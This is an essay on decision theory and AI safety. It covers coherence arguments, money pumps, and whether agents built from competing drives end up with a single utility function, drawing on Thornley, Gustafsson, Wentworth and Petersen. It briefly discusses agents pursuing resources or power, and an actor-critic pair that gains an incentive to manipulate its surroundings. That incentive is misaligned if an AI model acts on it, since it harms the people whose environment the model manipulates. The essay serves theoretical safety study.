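Adding hunger to the description of an outcome made it possible to describe one agent with a utility function, and adding a changing weight did the same for another. With enough added, any agent can be described this way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point to object to the claim that capable agents must be dangerous because they will act as expected-utility maximizers. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out the objection before answering it. Suppose an outcome is the entire history of the world, including the agent's actions. Then any agent, even one that only twitches on the ground, perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do after each history and 0 to anything else.

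The trick works on every failure in the table. The preferences of May's students seem to go in a circle, but the circle disappears if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different outcomes. So the theorem alone cannot show that a capable agent will pursue resources or power, because the twitching agent satisfies it too.

But a utility function of this kind is useless for prediction, because to write it down you must already know what the agent would do after every history. If an agent receives one of two sensor readings at each step, there are more than a million possible sequences of readings after 20 steps, and the function needs a separate entry for each. A weighted sum of two drives needs only two weights, which an observer can estimate from a few choices and then test on new ones.

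One way to make the theorem rule out some behaviour is to allow only utilities that depend on the final outcome, not on the actions that led to it. That excludes the twitcher's function, but it also excludes some ordinary wishes. In one of Grace's examples, a traveller pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. Judged by where the traveller ends up, the money was wasted, but the traveller wanted the trip itself. A better test is whether a variable added to the description of the outcome is simple and yields predictions that could turn out wrong. Hunger passes because one can measure it and check whether choices change as the formula implies. Pitis's changing weights also pass, but a list of everything the agent has ever done does not.

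Grace's own answer depends on what is inside the agent. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one enjoying a chat and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second couple has a reason to settle the conflict and drive off. Similarly, an agent whose real preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if some contrived utility function fits its current behavior. This seems right for agents that can notice such conflicts and alter themselves. Grace grants that it is not obvious what inside a creature should count as a preference. It is least obvious for agents like Simon's organism, which consists of little more than a few thresholds.

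### When the parts count as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use prediction to define when several parts count as one agent. They start with a detailed model of the parts, including how each would change its policy if something else changed, and then build a simpler model in which a single agent with one utility function replaces them. The parts count as one agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions, such as changing a part's goals or how the surroundings respond.

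They deal with the twitcher, a robot that would twitch whatever happened, by separating trivial agents from the rest. Any system maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same score, so describing it that way doesn't help predict what it will do. A non-trivial agent must be one that would change its policy, in at least some circumstances, if the world around it worked differently. This excludes the twitcher but not every contrived utility function, because a system that responds to changes in a pointless way could still pass.

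Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that parts with completely fixed policies cannot form a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model preserves all the information on which the agent acts. Tyrrell's hand-built free-flow animal looked for food, water and mates all its life, but it did not qualify as a non-trivial agent by this standard, because nothing in it could change its weights, even when food became scarce. Tyrrell and the animal together might have qualified, since Tyrrell adjusted the weights when the animal did badly. The proof does not rule out Dulberg and colleagues' four networks, which kept learning as their world changed.

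Parts can also form an agent with a goal that none of them has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic learns to predict the reward for each action and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version with a single decision, modelling the pair as one agent that maximizes reward correctly predicts its behaviour. This matters for safety analysis because a standard test for incentives, applied to the two parts, suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, but the pair does, since it obtains reward that way.

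Their last example tests arbitration rules directly, with citizens in place of drives. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of a set form. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that assumed nothing would change:

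| Voting rule | Error, one agent per country | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule picks the pollution level with the highest total value to the citizens and charges them so that it is in their interest to report their true values. It does well, as expected, because it is close to a weighted sum. The median vote is a kind of majority rule, but it does nearly as well because each citizen has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. When all the voters' preferences have this shape along a single line, the median favourite beats every alternative and majority preferences cannot form a circle. May's marriage candidates cannot be placed on such a line. But drives that disagree only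 about how far to stray from the den could decide by majority vote and still act as one agent.

Under the random-dictator rule, one citizen chosen by chance decides for the country. In the simulation, predictions that treated the country as one agent were less accurate than predictions that assumed no change. Much of the error comes from chance, since the no-change predictions were also poor. The result therefore shows that such a country is hard to predict, but it is weaker evidence about whether a body that handed control to a random drive would lack a goal of its own.

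## Money pumps: what inconsistent or incomplete preferences cost an agent

Majority voting, strict priority and the veto rule each violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but a violation does not by itself mean that the agent loses anything. The usual way to demonstrate a loss is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off than when it began, even though its preferences allow each trade. Some violations lead to much larger losses than others, and some cause no loss unless somebody sets out to exploit them.

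### Three trades around a circle

Suppose a robot's three drives decide by majority vote, and the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The robot holds A. A dealer offers C for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, and finally A for B and a penny. Each trade wins by two votes to one, as long as a penny matters less to the winning drives than the difference between the goods. After three trades the robot has A again and is three pennies poorer. All three drives would rather have kept the pennies, but the dealer can repeat the same trades.

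The robot has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A robot that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this. It can work out that if it held B, it would pay to get A back, so trading C for B would leave it with A and three fewer pennies. It prefers C to that outcome, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid one penny for something it prefers to A.

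Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a pump that works on agents with this kind of foresight. The dealer makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the robot accepts one. The robot can first pay a penny to keep A. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that, it can swap A for C. The robot reasons backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer then means getting B, and it prefers A less a penny to B. So it pays at once, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of such offers can extract more than a million dollars.

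A robot that considers only the current offer does better here. It refuses to pay, refuses B and takes C for free. But it loses all three pennies in the first pump, so foresight changes which pump works on an agent with circular preferences without making the agent safe.

### Two drives that disagree

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. A robot might have one drive for battery charge and another for coolant. It holds option A, 8 units of charge and 2 of coolant, written (8, 2). A dealer offers to swap it for option B, (2, 8). B is better by the coolant drive and worse by the charge drive, and the robot has no rate of exchange between charge and coolant.

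Suppose the robot accepts any trade on which its drives disagree. It takes B. The dealer then offers A-minus, (7, 2), for B. The drives disagree again, with their positions reversed, so the robot accepts. It now has one unit of charge less than it started with and has gained no coolant. Neither drive has contradictory preferences, and the robot's preferences are not circular.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997. It is weaker than the circular pump because the robot's preferences allow the second trade without requiring it. If the robot refuses, it keeps (2, 8), and the dealer has only swapped one bundle for another.

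### Thornley's rule

Writers on AI safety have often treated such pumps as examples of a general mathematical result. They argue that, by certain theorems, an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. They add that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that it will be representable in this way. Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT, replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist.

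Thornley reviews the results that people usually cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey give conditions under which a utility function fits an agent's preferences, but none of them concerns dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the "Dutch book" arguments about betting restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

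Money pumps depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley rejects one of these assumptions, proposing instead that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The robot can still trade (8, 2) for (2, 8), but the pump stops there because the robot cannot then accept (7, 2), which is worse than the (8, 2) it turned down.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes the robot act against its own preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the robot knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the robot gives up (8, 2) and later faces two options. The rule excludes the first because it is worse than (8, 2), leaving only the second, which is worse than the first. By transitivity, the second is also worse than (8, 2). Everything the robot could get by trading was therefore worse than what it had, so a robot with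 foresight would not have traded.

The original rule gives the wrong answer for some gambles. Suppose the robot gives up (8, 2) for a 90 per cent chance of (10, 2) and a 10 per cent chance of (1, 2), and ends up with (1, 2). If someone then offers it (7, 2), it should obviously accept, but the rule forbids this because (7, 2) is worse than (8, 2). When a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley limited the rule to situations in which the agent has learned nothing relevant since it turned down the earlier option.

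According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since developed a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The same paper notes that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires complete preferences, only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without contradiction. The charge and coolant robot meets this standard because any fixed rate of exchange between the two would fill its gaps.

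### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had helped to popularize coherence arguments, replied in the comments that he could supply the missing theorem. For transitivity, he would use the three-penny pump. For completeness, he would take any two goods that the agent could not compare and swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a pump, since an agent with no preference either way should not object. Once he had both conditions, he would use the complete class theorem to finish the proof.

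Thornley answered that the three-penny pump rules out only cyclic preferences, and an agent can avoid those without having fully transitive preferences. An agent with no preference between two goods can still refuse to swap one for the other, as the robot does when it declines (7, 2).

Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, arguing that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock because a rock has no preferences, but that this hardly refutes the theorem. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, is not dominated and cannot be viewed as an expected-utility maximizer, and for a description of what it does. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. As an example, he described an agent, however powerful, that prefers A to A-minus and cannot compare either with B. The theorem's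 proof requires completeness, because without it there is no single utility function with which to score the agent's policies.

This answer gave no example of the behaviour Yudkowsky had asked for, but the robot provides one. When offered (8, 2) or (2, 8), it takes the first on some days and the second on others. When offered (9, 2) or (2, 8), it also sometimes takes (2, 8), although it always prefers (9, 2) to (8, 2). If it were indifferent between (8, 2) and (2, 8), it would always take (9, 2) over (2, 8). So no single ranking of the three bundles fits its choices, yet the rule still keeps it from trading its way down to (7, 2). The example does not show that such a robot could become powerful, which was the other part of Yudkowsky's challenge.

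Another comment in the exchange pointed out that an agent can also be dominated by passing up a free gain. A robot that follows the veto rule avoids the pump by refusing the first trade, but the same refusal can make it miss such a gain. Suppose the dealer offers (2, 8) for (8, 2), and then (9, 2) for (2, 8). The robot again refuses the first trade, and ends with (8, 2) when it could have had (9, 2). Foresight doesn't help, because the robot can predict that its coolant drive would veto the second trade. Thornley makes this objection to a similar rule proposed by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Thornley's own rule avoids the problem only if refusing the first trade also counts as turning down (9, 2). The robot then can't keep (8, 2), so it must end with (2, 8) or (9, 2), neither of which is worse than anything it could have had.

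### Does the rule complete the agent's preferences?

Other commenters thought that an agent following Thornley's rule would end up behaving like an expected-utility maximizer. Charlie Steiner argued that such an agent might have incomplete preferences and a memory internally, but that after enough choices it would behave as though its preferences were complete. Lucius Bushnaq added that decision theory is only about behaviour, so if the agent's behaviour fits a utility function, it makes no difference whether the agent settled its preferences in advance or as it went along.

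If each of the robot's tanks holds a whole number of units from 0 to 10, there are 121 possible bundles. Turning down (8, 2) rules out the 26 bundles worse than it, and later turning down (2, 8) as well raises the total to 43. Many gaps remain among the other 78, such as the one between (9, 1) and (3, 8). Thornley had not yet settled on a reply to Steiner, but told another commenter with a similar worry that the agent must act as if its preferences were complete only after making a wide enough variety of decisions, which might take a very long time or never happen.

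Thornley replied to Bushnaq that coherence arguments already depend on more than behaviour. An agent might pay to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it is getting what it wants. Predicting that the agent will change therefore requires an assumption about what it cares about, and the same kind of assumption also allows an observer to detect incomplete preferences.

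The objection is strongest for an agent that lives a long time and receives many offers. Even then, the agent's eventual ranking depends on the order in which the offers came. For example, suppose one robot turned down (8, 2) for (2, 8), and an identical robot did the reverse. If both must now choose between (7, 2) and (2, 7), the first has to take (2, 7) and the second has to take (7, 2). A utility function could describe each robot afterwards, but nobody could have worked out either function from the robots' drives.

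### Which conditions have strong pumps

Gustafsson's strongest argument is against circular preferences. It works on agents with foresight and needs few assumptions beyond the principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could keep for free.

For completeness, Gustafsson builds a pump that seems to force an agent with foresight to lose. In the robot's case, it starts with (8, 2) and receives up to four offers, with the dealing again ending as soon as it accepts one. The offers are (7, 2), then (6, 2), then (2, 8), then (2, 7). If it refuses all four, it keeps (8, 2). The robot reasons backwards:

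- At the fourth offer, its drives would disagree about (2, 7), so it might accept.
- Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with (2, 7), which is worse than (2, 8), and cannot lead to anything better than (2, 8). So it would accept the third offer.
- The second offer is then a choice between (6, 2) and (2, 8). The drives disagree, so it might take (6, 2).
- Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending with (6, 2), which is worse than (7, 2), and cannot lead to anything that the robot prefers to (7, 2). So it accepts the first offer and loses a unit of charge.

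The robot accepts a loss to protect itself from its own later choices. Under Thornley's rule, it doesn't need this protection, because it would not take (2, 7) after refusing (2, 8), or (6, 2) after refusing (7, 2). It can safely refuse the first offer and finish with either (8, 2) or (2, 8).

The dispute is therefore about whether options that are no longer available should affect a choice. Gustafsson assumes they should not, a principle called decision-tree separability. Once the robot has given up (8, 2), that bundle is a sunk cost, and it would be odd for it to affect the choice between the remaining options. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that even the far-sighted agents in Gustafsson's book share this assumption. Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to a plan and concedes that one of them would block the completeness pump, but argues that an agent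 with no preference for keeping to the plan would not be irrational to abandon it.

This may be right as a claim about rationality, but it is weak as a prediction about advanced AI, because an agent that can foresee the pump has an obvious reason to remember what it has turned down. Doing so never requires it to act against a preference. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain several supposed errors in human choice, including people's tendency to stay with what they have and to honour sunk costs. These habits may be useful to an agent with incomplete preferences.

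Thornley's proof assumes that preferences are transitive, but *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it respects the principle that an agent should not prefer one option to another that never turns out worse. It also argues that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences.

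The robot can keep its preferences transitive only by giving up the principle. Suppose a coin toss puts (8, 2) in one of two closed boxes and (2, 8) in the other, and someone then adds a unit of charge to the left box. The left box now averages (6, 5) and the right (5, 5), so a robot whose drives compare averages prefers the left. But if the left box holds (9, 2), the right holds (2, 8), and if the left holds (3, 8), the right holds (8, 2). The robot cannot compare either pair, so the right box never turns out worse. Preferring the extra unit of charge still seems sensible, so for such an agent the principle looks easier to give up than transitivity.

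Independence also has a strong pump, which works against the strongest-bid rule. In the earlier example, that rule ranked drinking above the spot between the food and the water, by 9 to 6, but scored a coin toss between eating and the spot at 8 and a toss between eating and drinking at only 5. Suppose the animal faces the first toss and, if it lands on the spot, will be offered a drink instead. It would accept, so the toss is really between eating and drinking. If it could prevent the later offer at a loss of 1 to each drive, it would accept that loss, because 7 beats 5. But it could have had the full 8 by declining the drink. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions rely on completeness, but the animal can't avoid the pump that way, since strongest bids can rank every pair of options.

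Violating continuity exposes an agent only to something close to a money pump. An animal that gives safety strict priority would give up the same meal to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death or a one-in-a-billion risk. Its behaviour looks extravagant, but it isn't guaranteed to lose, because there is always some chance that giving up the meal saves its life.

### What a reactive robot lacks

Thornley's rule requires an agent to remember past offers and predict future ones. A purely reactive robot can do neither, because it computes each action from its current drives and sensor readings. When it holds (2, 8) and is offered (7, 2), it must respond the same way whether or not it gave up (8, 2) a minute ago. If it accepts trades whenever its drives disagree, it can therefore be pumped from (8, 2) to (7, 2).

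The memory can be small when the robot has only a few drives. The robot can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option, because the better one already rules out everything the worse one would. If each need has 11 possible levels, the robot never has to remember more than 11 options with two drives, 91 with three, or 891 with four.

Changing needs are a greater difficulty. A robot that gave up (8, 2) in the morning may have run down to (1, 5) by the evening. If it applies the rule mechanically, it will refuse (7, 2) even if it urgently needs charge. To use the rule sensibly, it has to distinguish what it lost by trading from what it used up by working, so it must treat "(8, 2) this morning" and "(8, 2) tonight" as different options. To do this, it needs a model of how its body changes over time.

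A robot without such a model can use cruder protection. The veto rule prevents the loss without needing memory, but it also makes the robot miss gains. The feedback loop in the basal ganglia model, which favours whatever the animal is already doing, would also make a robot less likely to swap (8, 2) for (2, 8) and then swap back for less. The loop acts as a memory of the current activity only, and a large enough difference in salience overrides it.

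### When nobody works the pump

A money pump works only if someone or something offers the agent the right trades in the right order. The thirsty mice that switched back and forth between two spouts lost nothing by switching, because neither spout offered less each time they returned. Simon's organism never meets anyone offering such trades. Preferences that a clever opponent could exploit may do no harm to agents like these.

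Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that this limits what we can infer about advanced AI from money pumps. Immunity from a hypothetical exploiter brings no benefit. A real one would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. If an AI system had circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral could profit. Even that person may have easier ways to exploit the system. People usually exploit each other through force, fraud or better information, all of which work just as well on a perfect expected-utility maximizer.

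Making an agent immune to money pumps also has drawbacks. The effort spent on making its preferences consistent could instead go into making it harder to deceive. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, full consistency takes more computation than it can manage. An AI system with circular preferences might also prefer not to build a successor without them. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider a change for the worse.

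Bales cites company boards as evidence that organizations can do well without being immune to money pumps. Many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Either money pumps are rare or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. The comparison is only suggestive, because board members can remember the last meeting and refuse to pay to reverse a decision, which a simple voting robot cannot do.

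Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems toward expected-utility maximization, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk, but not all the way. Bales is less sympathetic to Thornley on completeness, and suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI will behave.

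As Bales acknowledges, an agent can be money-pumped without anyone exploiting it, because ordinary events can present the same sequence of choices. If a robot's drives rank three work sites in a circle, it will drive from each to the next until its battery is flat, losing charge on each trip as the dealer's customer loses pennies on each trade. The wheeled robot that kept approaching and losing the same cylinder wasted time in a similar loop, although the cause was a fault in its feedback rather than circular preferences.

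## Whether drives would bargain their way to a single utility function

A robot that lets each drive veto any change is safe from money pumps, but it can miss gains that take two steps to reach. In "Why Subagents?" (2019), John Wentworth treated this arrangement as a reasonable alternative to a utility function. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell reversed this view, arguing that the drives would do better if they agreed to give up their vetoes, and that a robot whose drives had done so would maximize expected utility.

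### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth's committee has two members choosing a pizza. One cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee swaps one pizza for another only if neither member objects. It will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, but it won't trade between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

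No series of trades can exploit this committee, because it accepts a trade only if it leaves no member worse off. Yet no utility function over pizzas fits its choices, because its preferences are incomplete. If it were indifferent between the two toppings, an extra penny would make it swap, but it refuses because a penny does not make up for a lost topping.

Wentworth also showed the converse. If preferences over a finite number of options don't go in circles, some veto committee has exactly those preferences, however many gaps they contain. Two members are enough for the pizzas, but 2*n* options may need as many as *n* members. The committee may be only a description, as a utility function may be, since an agent can have gaps in its preferences without having separate parts.

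Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Each trader can refuse any trade in their own goods. Markets are famously hard to exploit, but a market does not in general have a utility function. Its holdings depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades. After a boom that enriched bold traders, the market will hold different assets than after a slump that enriched cautious ones, even at the same prices.

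Wentworth accepted a reader's point that the result depends mostly on the requirement of unanimity. It therefore has little bearing on drives that compete by strongest bid or majority vote. It applies best where each drive can block decisions that affect its concern.

### Signing away the vetoes

The 2023 argument gives David and John these utilities for three pizzas:

| Pizza | David | John | Total |
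|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose that half the time John and David hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. The other half, they hold anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. If each can veto a swap, John blocks the anchovy and David blocks the pepperoni, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. David's utility averages 2.0 and John's averages 1.5.

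Now suppose that, before they know which offer will come, they sign a contract waiving both vetoes. They then eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so David averages 2.5 and John 2.0. Each loses 1 under one offer and gains 2 under the other.

David and John would not always agree to a full waiver. Suppose the anchovy offer comes one time in four, half as often as before, and the pepperoni offer comes the other three times. With vetoes, David averages 2.5 and John 1.25. Waiving both vetoes would raise John's average to 2.5, but David would refuse to sign because he would give way much more often than John, and his own average would fall to 2.25.

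They can solve this by tossing a coin. John always gives way on anchovy, while David gives way on pepperoni only if the coin lands heads. David then averages 2.625 and John 1.75, so both do better than with vetoes. A biased coin would also work, as long as David gives way more than a sixth but less than two thirds of the time.

The same reasoning gives a general test for two offers like these. Some contract benefits both David and John if David's gain from one offer times John's gain from the other is larger than the product of their losses. Here the products are 2 × 2 and 1 × 1, so such a contract exists. The test does not require a common scale, because multiplying all of David's utilities by ten would multiply both products by ten and leave the comparison unchanged. Two drives could therefore both benefit from a contract even with no rate of exchange between them.

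The contract sets a rate of exchange between John's and David's utilities. In the even case, the committee trades mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, as if it were maximizing the totals in the table. In the uneven case, it always prefers anchovy to mushroom but tosses a coin between anchovy and pepperoni. That fits a sum in which David's utilities count twice as much as John's, which gives anchovy and pepperoni 7 each and mushroom 4. If coin tosses are allowed, any contract that cannot be improved for one member without hurting the other maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi derived the same form from unanimity and the four axioms.

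However, the weights depend on the offers as well as on the members' preferences. If the anchovy offer came three times out of four, John would be the one who needed the coin, and his utilities would count double. Someone who knew exactly what David and John liked, but not which offers they expected when they signed, could not predict the committee's utility function.

### What a deal between drives requires

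The contract works only if both members foresee which offers might come and sign before they know which one will. Once John knows that the next offer is anchovy, he can only lose by waiving his veto. The members also need something to trade. If nobody ever offers pepperoni, John has nothing to gain from any contract, and the committee keeps its vetoes.

The members also need roughly the same beliefs. Suppose that the two offers are in fact equally likely, but each member gives a 90 per cent probability to the one that requires a sacrifice from him. David and John then each expect to lose 0.7 from a full waiver. Adding a coin flip to the contract does not help, because any contract that David expects to be good enough for him looks bad to John. If each instead gives a 90 per cent probability to the offer that benefits him, each expects to gain 1.7 and they sign at once. Their forecasts cannot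 both be right, and if David's is correct, John ends up 0.7 worse off than under the vetoes.

Even a contract that both members want may not hold. If neither can bind the other, these are their averages in the even case:

| | David waives | David vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| John waives | David 2.5, John 2.0 | David 3.0, John 1.0 |
| John vetoes | David 1.5, John 2.5 | David 2.0, John 1.5 |

John and David are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by vetoing, whatever the other does, so both veto, although both would prefer that neither did.

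Repetition can give both members a reason to keep the deal. Suppose that an offer comes every day and that one broken promise permanently restores the vetoes. A member that breaks its promise avoids a loss of 1 today but forgoes an average of 0.5 a day from tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, that future loss has a present value of 4.5, so both members keep the deal. With a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues used for their four networks, the present value is only 0.5, and the member whose turn it is to lose will break the deal. Short-sighted drives would therefore need someone to build the agreement into them.

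A drive that can't plan can't bargain. Hunger in a simple animal, for example, is a signal that rises and falls, so its rate of exchange with thirst has to be set by a designer, evolution or a training process, such as the genetic search that Humphrys used for the house robot.

When a designer or evolution sets the weights for the drives, it applies its own standard of success. Humphrys's search could shrink a drive's influence to almost nothing if that drive earned few points in the simulated house, and evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants. The resulting agent may still have stable weights, but they would be explained by what designers and selection reward. The contract argument no longer explains them, because it requires every drive to gain.

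Drives that cannot plan may also keep more influence than a fresh negotiation would give them. The essay *Coalitional agency* describes an agent's goals bargaining with one another while the agent tries to make them more systematic. It suggests that even a "dumb" subagent can stay influential among much cleverer ones if it locked in its influence early. How the agent's goals develop would then depend heavily on where they started. For example, a thirst drive with an early veto over going without water might keep that veto long after the rest of the agent had learned to manage its reserves.

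### Planning instead of vetoing

Thornley, whose case against coherence theorems relied on incomplete preferences, replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only a short-sighted veto rule. Their committee passes up gains because it uses that rule, and an agent with the same incomplete preferences could use a different one.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) works out such a way of choosing. In the discussion of the article, Petersen traces Wentworth and Lorell's result to the assumptions that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Petersen's rule makes neither assumption.

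The rule refines one that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, called Strong Maximality. The agent strikes out every option that is worse than another available option. It then strikes out any option that it considers exactly as good as one already struck out, and repeats this step until it can strike out no more. It may choose any option that remains. Bradley proved that at least one option always remains if and only if the preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. Agents with incomplete preferences can meet this condition, called Suzumura consistency, without being fully transitive.

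Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies the test to whole plans. At each point the agent considers every plan still open to it and keeps those that pass. If any of these would also have passed at every earlier point, it chooses one of them. Otherwise it may choose any plan that passes now. This never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it uses the earlier points only to choose between plans that are acceptable now.

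For the robot that starts with 8 units of charge and 2 of coolant, the rule excludes any plan that ends with (7, 2), because the robot could keep (8, 2). When the last offer is (9, 2) instead, the rule excludes keeping (8, 2), the state in which the veto robot gets stuck.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never stumbles into one or passes up a sure gain. The article proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality is enough for this in several settings:

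- when the agent knows what every plan leads to;
- when chance plays a part and the agent makes a new plan at each step, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent would do afterwards;
- when chance plays a part and the agent reasons backwards from its last decision, even without that proviso.

Strong Maximality alone does not give an agent that reasons backwards the same protection. The look at earlier points is needed.

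In the even pizza case, an agent following Petersen's rule with David and John's preferences would never keep both vetoes, since waiving both is better for each of them. But the rule allows the other three plans in the table, so the agent could accept anchovy whenever it is offered and refuse to give it up, which is ideal for David and bad for John. The agent avoids the waste of keeping both vetoes without settling how much each member counts.

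Petersen's rule even permits both vetoes in the uneven case if the agent has no coin. Waiving both leaves David worse off, and waiving either one alone leaves somebody worse off, so no available plan is better for both. Yet keeping both vetoes doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the two members' utilities. Refusing anchovy would require John to count at least twice as much as David, and refusing pepperoni would require David to count at least twice as much as John. The agent therefore avoids dominated strategies without maximizing a weighted sum of its parts' utilities. If it has a coin, though, the double veto is dominated again. An agent that can randomize, or that faces enough similar choices to alternate between them, has much less room to depart from a weighted sum without following a dominated strategy.

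### Whether the gaps close over time

Wentworth doubted that the rule preserves incomplete preferences in any useful sense. On Wentworth's reading, the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the outset and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. If so, the rule moves completion to the start instead of preventing it.

Petersen answers that an agent can choose an option without its preferences requiring that choice. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will arrive. That doesn't show that the mule prefers hay, because it may set off towards the water if it is returned to the start.

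One of Petersen's examples, put in the robot's terms, helps to divide the question. The robot will choose between (8, 2) and (2, 9), then between (9, 2) and (2, 8), and will keep both bundles. It has four plans:

| Bundles chosen | Total charge | Total coolant |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) and (9, 2) | 17 | 4 |
| (8, 2) and (2, 8) | 10 | 10 |
| (2, 9) and (9, 2) | 11 | 11 |
| (2, 9) and (2, 8) | 4 | 17 |

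The rule excludes the plan that ends with 10 of each, because another plan ends with 11 of each. It permits the other three plans. Petersen points out that treating the robot as indifferent between charge and coolant would wrongly exclude some of them.

But the example also supports Wentworth. The plan that the rule excludes is the only one that fits no fixed rate of exchange. In that plan, the robot takes (8, 2) over (2, 9), giving up seven units of coolant for six of charge, and takes (2, 8) over (9, 2), giving up seven units of charge for six of coolant. When the robot knows about both choices in advance, it can no longer make the pair of choices that would have revealed the gap in its preferences.

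So Wentworth seems right about a single life whose choices the agent foresees, and there will be fewer exceptions the more choices it foresees. Petersen is right that nothing in the robot's preferences determines the rate, so identical robots may settle on different rates.

All this assumes that the agent knows which options it may face. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that repeated choice will gradually complete an agent's preferences, and concedes that it can happen when the agent meets options it had never considered. A robot that has given up (8, 2) for (2, 8), expecting no further offers, will always refuse a surprise offer of (7, 2). From outside, the robot seems to prefer (2, 8) to (7, 2), although it cannot compare them.

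Petersen proves limits on the effect. If the agent discovers only new ways to reach outcomes it already knew about, it can choose as freely as before. If it discovers new outcomes, it can still choose freely among outcomes that it cannot compare and that are not worse than anything else it has preferences about. These results do not cover chance events.

Another result gives a minimum number of outcomes among which the choice always stays open. It applies only when outcomes fall into separate classes, where each outcome can be compared with every other in its class but with none outside it. For example, someone might rank job offers by salary within each profession but be unable to compare offers across professions. With five professions, the choice among the best offer from each would always stay open.

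Competing drives do not usually sort outcomes in this way. The robot can compare (8, 2) with (9, 3), and (9, 3) with (2, 3), but not (8, 2) with (2, 3), so its bundles don't divide into classes. That leaves the earlier result, which protects only outcomes that nothing else beats. If each tank holds up to ten units, (10, 10) beats every other bundle and the result protects no choice. If the robot can carry only ten units in total, the 11 bundles from (10, 0) to (0, 10) are unbeaten and the choice among them stays free, so scarcity keeps some of the conflict between drives unresolved.

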